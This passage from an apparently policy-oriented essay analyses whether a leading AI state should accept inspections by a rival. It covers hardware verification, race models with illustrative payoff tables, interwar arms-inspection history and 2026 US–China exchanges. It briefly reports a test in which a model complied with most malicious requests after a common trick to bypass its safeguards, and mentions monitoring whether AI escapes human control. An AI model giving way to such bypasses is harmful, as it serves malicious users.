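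Network taps are more promising because they don't need the most advanced chips. Engineers could build them from older, simpler chips that both sides can examine, or each side could install its own tap on the same cable and check that the hashes match. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* takes a similar approach to the sealed facility. Fast chips that neither side fully trusts would redo the computations, while much simpler devices would hash the data and control what leaves the facility. Repeating runs on different equipment would expose a chip that gave false results. Harack and colleagues also suggest developing the tools in public and offering prizes to anyone who finds a flaw, which would let the two countries cooperate without pooling secrets.

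Neither taps nor attestation can cover hardware the host has not declared. Cankaya and colleagues put undeclared compute "fully outside of the scope" of their design. Secret sites are therefore as much a problem for machines as for inspectors who count chips. This limitation affects the two countries unequally, because a closed state can hide a site more easily than an open one. The leader might submit its whole programme to the machines and receive a truthful report on only part of its rival's.

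Researchers have also shown that people with physical access can defeat some kinds of secure hardware. A host always has physical access to its own chips, so it might forge their reports unless cameras and seals, or inspectors, prevented it. Under equal terms, those inspectors would also enter the leader's data centres, though to inspect equipment, not code.

### How much of the third premise survives

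If the tools work as designed, equal inspections hardly expose the leader's extra know-how. The rival does learn the amount of hardware, the timing of large jobs and the layout of the buildings where engineers install the taps. Most of this is targeting information, and the leader doesn't necessarily have more of that to lose.

Harack and colleagues suggest a way to reduce even this exposure, though they call it highly speculative. Inspectors would examine a small data centre inside a shipping container. The host would then seal the container and move it to a secret location, from which it would keep sending evidence of what its chips were doing. This would mainly help a government that worried more about attack than about copying, and that government may well be the follower.

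If the tools work only in part, the leader's risk takes a different form. Human inspectors may leak a little on every visit, whereas a sealed facility could leak nothing for years and then, if somebody broke its security, lose a complete model. In the worked example, ordinary inspections cost the leader 1 and gave the follower 4. Suppose that machine checks cost the leader only 0.1 and give the follower 0.4 as long as the facility is secure, but that a failure raises these figures to 3 and 12. If the chance of failure is b, the leader's expected loss is

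c = 0.1(1 − b) + 3b = 0.1 + 2.9b

and the follower's expected gain is four times as much. If the agreement is still worth 10 to each side, the leader refuses when k, its sensitivity to the gap, exceeds (10 − c) / 5c.

| Chance that the facility fails | Leader's expected loss | Leader refuses when k exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 19.8 |
| 3% | 0.19 | 10.5 |
| 10% | 0.39 | 4.9 |
| 30% | 0.97 | 1.9 |
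| 50% | 1.55 | 1.1 |

With these invented numbers, the leader should prefer machines to inspectors who read its code unless the chance of failure is above about 31%. But the leader loses only 0.2 from the narrow inspections in the previous section, and it loses less from machines only if their chance of failure is below about 3%. A leader that can get what it wants from a limit on chips therefore has little reason to put its code and weights in a sealed facility. The machines are more useful for rules that counting chips can't check, such as limits on training methods. Nobody has a good estimate of how likely a facility is to fail when a major power attacks it, and Harack's doubts about protecting state secrets make a figure as low as 3% hard to believe for today's hardware.

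The leader can also reduce the damage from a leak by delaying the check. Harack and colleagues list such a delay among the terms that states could negotiate. The hashes fix the evidence on the day the work is done, so the company could wait before taking its records to the facility. If the follower's methods are six months behind, as assumed earlier, a leak after three months would save it three months at most. But the follower would also discover any violation by the leader three months late, and under equal terms the leader would have to wait just as long. Both might accept that for a rule about training methods, but not for a ban on models that could do serious harm within weeks.

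## The reply that the leader gains from watching its rivals

The two previous replies concern ways to reduce what the leader reveals, and a third concerns what it learns in return. Under equal terms, the leader's inspectors also enter the follower's data centres. The realist's fifth premise is that what they learn there doesn't make up for what the leader exposes. But the leader has reasons to watch the follower besides learning how to build better AI, and these make the premise harder to accept.

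### What a leader wants to know

A leader will want to know whether its rival has a hidden programme, but most of the value of knowing this is already included in the agreement's benefit (B in the worked example). The value of knowing how fast the rival is closing the gap is separate. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated in 2026 that Chinese organisations would have a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which is very good at hacking, by the end of the year. That would give the United States about four months to strengthen its defences. The estimate assumes that China is about eight months behind. If the lag were four months, as it has been at times, there would be no time left. The gap may also affect how the follower behaves. In the mathematical model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't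 use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

The leader also has reason to ask whether its rival's systems are safe. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, reports that only three of the top 13 had published any safety test results by 2025. It also cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. A government can learn this much without inspectors when a rival publishes its models' weights, so inspectors would add most on models that the rival keeps to itself.

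Such knowledge is probably worth more to the leader than to the follower. A leader can use part of its lead to be more cautious, but only if it knows how large the lead is. Suppose it thinks the follower is equally likely to be two or eight months behind, and it would like to stop for four months to fix a safety problem. Suppose also that the leader gains 4 units of value by stopping if the follower is eight months behind, but loses 6 if the follower is two months behind and overtakes it. Stopping loses 1 unit on average, so the leader carries on. If its inspectors can find out how far behind the follower is, the leader stops only when the gap is eight months, and gains 4 units half of the time. The knowledge is therefore worth 2 units on average.

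The follower has no lead to use up, and it can judge from the products on sale roughly how far ahead the leader is. But it can also change its plans in response to what it learns, for instance if an inspection reveals that a very large training run has succeeded.

In the main worked example, the leader gained 9 from the agreement and the follower 14. If the leader's intelligence is worth 2, the leader gains 11, the gap shrinks from 5 to 3, and

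U = 11 − 3k.

The leader now refuses only if k, its sensitivity to the gap, is above about 3.7, compared with 1.8 before. The fifth premise is still true here, since the follower gains more from the inspections than the leader does, but the leader is much more likely to sign. If the intelligence is worth i, the leader refuses when

k > (9 + i) / (5 − i)

and once i reaches 5 there is no gap left to object to. Nobody has measured i for AI.

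### France and Britain between the wars

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's armed forces, and Allied inspectors went to Germany to enforce the limits. According to Coe and Vaynman, British and French officials thought the inspections worked. The Allies withdrew the inspectors in the 1920s, and British officials began to worry whether they could still see what Germany was doing.

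France had more to fear from a German recovery, because Germany still had plenty of men of military age and aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production. When the great powers discussed general limits on land and air forces, France insisted on inspections because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany was still the weaker country. This is about the closest historical example of a leader wanting inspections so that it could watch a follower.

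Britain resisted inspections. The Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. France was one of the countries Britain most wanted to hide this from. Britain had guaranteed French security against a German attack in the Locarno treaty of 1925, and an inspection would have shown the French how little that guarantee was worth.

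American officials came closer to the realist's view. They thought the United States would lose more than it gained from on-site inspections, partly because Japan might learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

The powers limited large warships, which spies and newspapers could monitor without anyone's permission, but never agreed to limit land or air forces. The Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear about any new battleship.

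The French case only partly supports the reply. The inspections that had worked were one-sided, since no Germans inspected France, and a government that is eager to inspect others may be much less eager to be inspected. The three governments also differed in what they feared most. France feared a particular rival that was likely to grow stronger, while Britain feared that others would see how weak it was. The United States resembles France in its worry about China, but it would be more like Britain if its lead in AI were smaller than it seems.

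### Does knowing more make a race safer?

Knowledge that helps one state could still make the world more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a mathematical model of a race to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team in the race has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − h to everyone else, where h is the hostility between the teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so if h is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

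Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing safety just below s − D, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − D. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − h)s. The follower has no reason to undercut the leader as long as s is no more than D/h, so the leader sets s at D/h, up to a maximum of 1. With h at 1, the leader accepts a 20% chance of disaster if it is ahead by 0.8, and an 80% chance if it is ahead by only 0.2.

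When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take large risks and strong ones don't. A weak team wins only if its rival is weak too, so a dangerous winner is less likely. The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. A higher μ means skill matters more relative to risk-taking.

| Hostility (h) | Range of capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Each team knows its own capability | Both teams know both capabilities |
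|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row, but it means not knowing even one's own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when nobody knew how hard it would be to build such an AI. It is much less true of companies that now measure their models every week. The more useful comparison is between the last two columns. Learning about the rival makes disaster more likely in the second and fourth rows and less likely in the third.

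Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. In their model of two states, a state whose score is higher by r wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−mr))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, the winner is random. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and 99% if m is 50.

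Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that knowing the rival's capability can make the race more dangerous when hostility is high and decisiveness is very high. The result reverses as decisiveness falls, at an m of about 6 in the example they plot. It reverses because information has two effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut corners to get ahead. When luck matters a great deal, cutting corners gains little even for close rivals, so the second effect fades.

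The disagreement therefore depends on how decisive a small lead in AI would be. Small leads haven't been very decisive so far, as companies have kept overtaking one another every few months. Someone who expects that the first company to automate AI research will pull away from the others should assume a high m and worry more about telling rivals how close they are.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's. These races are more dangerous regardless of what the states know, because each state bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit. The AI race is probably of this kind, since both countries use and release powerful models. If so, the leader has a direct interest in whether the follower is careful.

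The missile race of the 1950s has been used to illustrate the danger of poor information. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds by 1959. The United States believed it was behind and hurried to build its own. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Inspectors could have exposed the bluff much earlier. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it knew it was ahead. Fear of being behind can't be the whole explanation, and better information might not have prevented much of the race.

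In both race models, the states learn how capable their rivals are, but they can't agree to stop or check whether anyone has. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competing firms and examines how well they can observe whether a rival has stopped. When the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, each firm would like to stop if and only if its rivals do. If the firms can't observe this well, they end up in a war of attrition, each continuing in the hope that the others will give up first. Knowing what a rival is doing can therefore make restraint possible, even if knowing how capable it is makes the race worse. Inspectors who confirm only that no training run exceeded a limit would mostly reveal what a state is doing rather than how capable it is.

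It is also uncertain whether a leader that learns it is far ahead will slow down. In Armstrong and colleagues' model it does, because it can choose any level of safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) allows states only to pause completely or to race with a 15% risk of catastrophe, arguing that governments decide this way. In that model, confidence in winning might encourage the leader to race. The earlier estimate that intelligence is worth 2 assumed that the leader wanted to use its time for safety.

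The realist can also use Armstrong and colleagues' formula to make an argument that isn't in their paper. If h is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.8, a leak that closes a quarter of the gap reduces the lead to 0.6. If the agreement then collapses and the race resumes, the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 40%, which is bad for the follower too.

### Freezes, ceilings and the follower's objection

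The rule that comes with inspections may shift the balance between the two states more than anything the inspectors see. A freeze keeps the leader ahead because both sides stop where they are, while a common ceiling lets the follower advance until it reaches the ceiling. If the ceiling is set at the leader's present level and the follower is seven months behind, the lead could disappear in about seven months. A ceiling below both sides' present levels could remove the lead at once if both also had to give up their models above the ceiling.

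Suppose a freeze protects a lead that the leader would otherwise have lost, making the freeze worth 3 more to the leader and 3 less to the follower, and that a low ceiling does the opposite. The table adds these effects to the worked example. All the values are illustrative.

| Agreement | Leader's gain | Follower's gain | Who gains less | That state refuses when k exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
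| Leak only | 9 | 14 | Leader | 1.8 |
| Leak and intelligence | 11 | 14 | Leader | 3.7 |
| The same, with a freeze | 14 | 11 | Follower | 3.7 |
| The same, with a low ceiling | 8 | 17 | Leader | 0.9 |

Under a freeze, the follower has the same relative-gains objection that the leader had before. The Soviet Union had this objection in 1964, when a missile freeze would have kept it behind. A low ceiling gives the leader much more reason to refuse, and most of that reason is unrelated to inspectors.

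If the freeze moved only 1.5 from the follower to the leader, each side would gain 12.5 and neither would object. The leaked know-how would in effect compensate the follower for staying behind. *The IAEA Solution* proposes a deliberate version of this trade, a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The leader would presumably prefer the pact to leaks, because it could choose what to share.

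Beijing's response to calls for a slowdown partly echoes the follower's objection. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. Two days later, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called for open and inclusive development, but did not say whether China would accept a slowdown. Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* reports that the question put to him also mentioned Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatens American security, so it is hard to tell how much of his answer was about slowing down.

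An editorial in the state-backed Global Times was more direct, saying that Amodei really wanted to curb Chinese AI and preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. The newspaper doesn't speak for the foreign ministry, but its suspicion had some basis. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reports that Amodei had also argued that the United States should keep its lead and tighten export controls. To China, a slowdown on those terms would look a lot like a forced freeze while its rival kept the better chips.

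Chinese officials have not dismissed the dangers of AI. Mint reports that the country's internet regulator updated its safety framework to stress monitoring whether AI might escape human control. Before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many observers took as a statement of China's conditions. According to Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), CCTV used the post to ask Washington to distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition, and to show first that any rules applied equally to its own companies, including through third-party audits. These conditions concern the terms of an agreement and leave room for one that doesn't fix China in second place.

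### Racing, spying and export controls

A leader that refuses inspections still has to deal with its rival some other way. If both race, neither can be sure who is ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that this uncertainty, and the fear of being overtaken, could be severely destabilising. Scholars since Thucydides have treated shifts in power between states as a cause of war. The paper also warns that a race would probably encourage states to automate decisions about nuclear weapons.

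The leader can also spy. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies set up a joint organisation to study Chinese technology, and that they use satellites, infrared sensors and records of chip sales to locate rivals' computing power. A realist would prefer spying to inspection wherever it works, because the leader doesn't have to open its own buildings in return. But a government can't tell what its spies have missed. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for years after the Gulf War, and according to Coe and Vaynman, the outside world discovered it only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law happened to defect after a family dispute.

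Export controls are a third option. Anthropic thinks talks with China on AI safety have the best prospects when the United States has a large advantage, and that a close race would make companies and governments on both sides less careful. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power for AI as China. It thinks stricter controls could raise the ratio to well over a hundred and add several months to the American lead. By an industry estimate, preventing distillation might add another seven months. In the best case, the lead could exceed two years.

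A longer lead would give the leader more time to be careful, but it would not show what the follower was doing. IFP also points out that thieves could erase the lead by stealing model weights, and that training efficiency may be increasing at least tenfold a year, so dangerous abilities will eventually spread anyway.

The United States could sign an agreement and keep its controls, so controls and inspections aren't necessarily alternatives. But if China insisted that the United States drop the controls, and if they benefited the United States by 3 and harmed China by 3, the effect would be the same as that of the low ceiling in the table, and the leader would refuse at a k of only 0.9.

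### Who wants verification in 2026

IFP has the most detailed American plan. It proposes a consortium of government, companies and charities to develop verification tools, with shared hardware for testing, prizes for teams that cheat without being caught, and eventually a data centre that outsiders can fully verify. By an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of verification. IFP also wants the US government to use its dialogue with China to discuss which tools each side would use, and whether the two governments or a third party should do the auditing.

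IFP expects the intelligence to come mainly from American agencies and wants verification tools to reveal as little as possible, so its argument isn't quite that the leader gains from watching its rivals. It suggests, for example, a trusted AI inspector that answers a single question about compliance and then has its memory wiped. The leader would learn almost nothing from such an inspector about how fast the follower was progressing.

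Narrow inspections therefore reduce the leader's intelligence as well as its losses. In the worked example, they cut the leak to 0.2 for the leader and 0.8 for the follower. If they also reduce the intelligence from 2 to 0.4, the leader gains 10.2 and the follower 10.8, and the leader refuses only if k is above 17. The leader is still much better off than with broad inspections, even though it learns only a fifth as much. A leader needs the intelligence as compensation mainly when inspectors see a lot.

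The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, argues that talks on slowing AI require self-interest but not trust. It asked the two governments to set up a channel for urgent safety concerns, agree on what counts as a genuine threat, create a working group, publish their research on controlling AI, and have their presidents issue a joint statement. Only the channel resembles anything in the published September terms, and none of the five proposals calls for sending inspectors.

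The think tank's view of China's interests also complicates the reply, because it suggests that intelligence about safety would not benefit only the leader. The think tank suspects that the Chinese Communist Party worries less about Chinese companies than about an American one rushing out a model that nobody can control. If so, the follower also has a strong reason to watch the leader, whose systems are more powerful and may be more dangerous. The leader loses little if the follower learns only that the leader's safeguards work, and both sides gain if this makes a panicked reaction less likely.

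The Trump administration was unconvinced in September. Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" and said that the United States had to beat China, according to Mint. Scott Bessent ruled out a pause on 8 September "because the Chinese won't pause". This prediction is a good reason not to pause alone, but a weaker reason to refuse an agreement with inspections, under which the United States would slow down only if it could see China doing the same.
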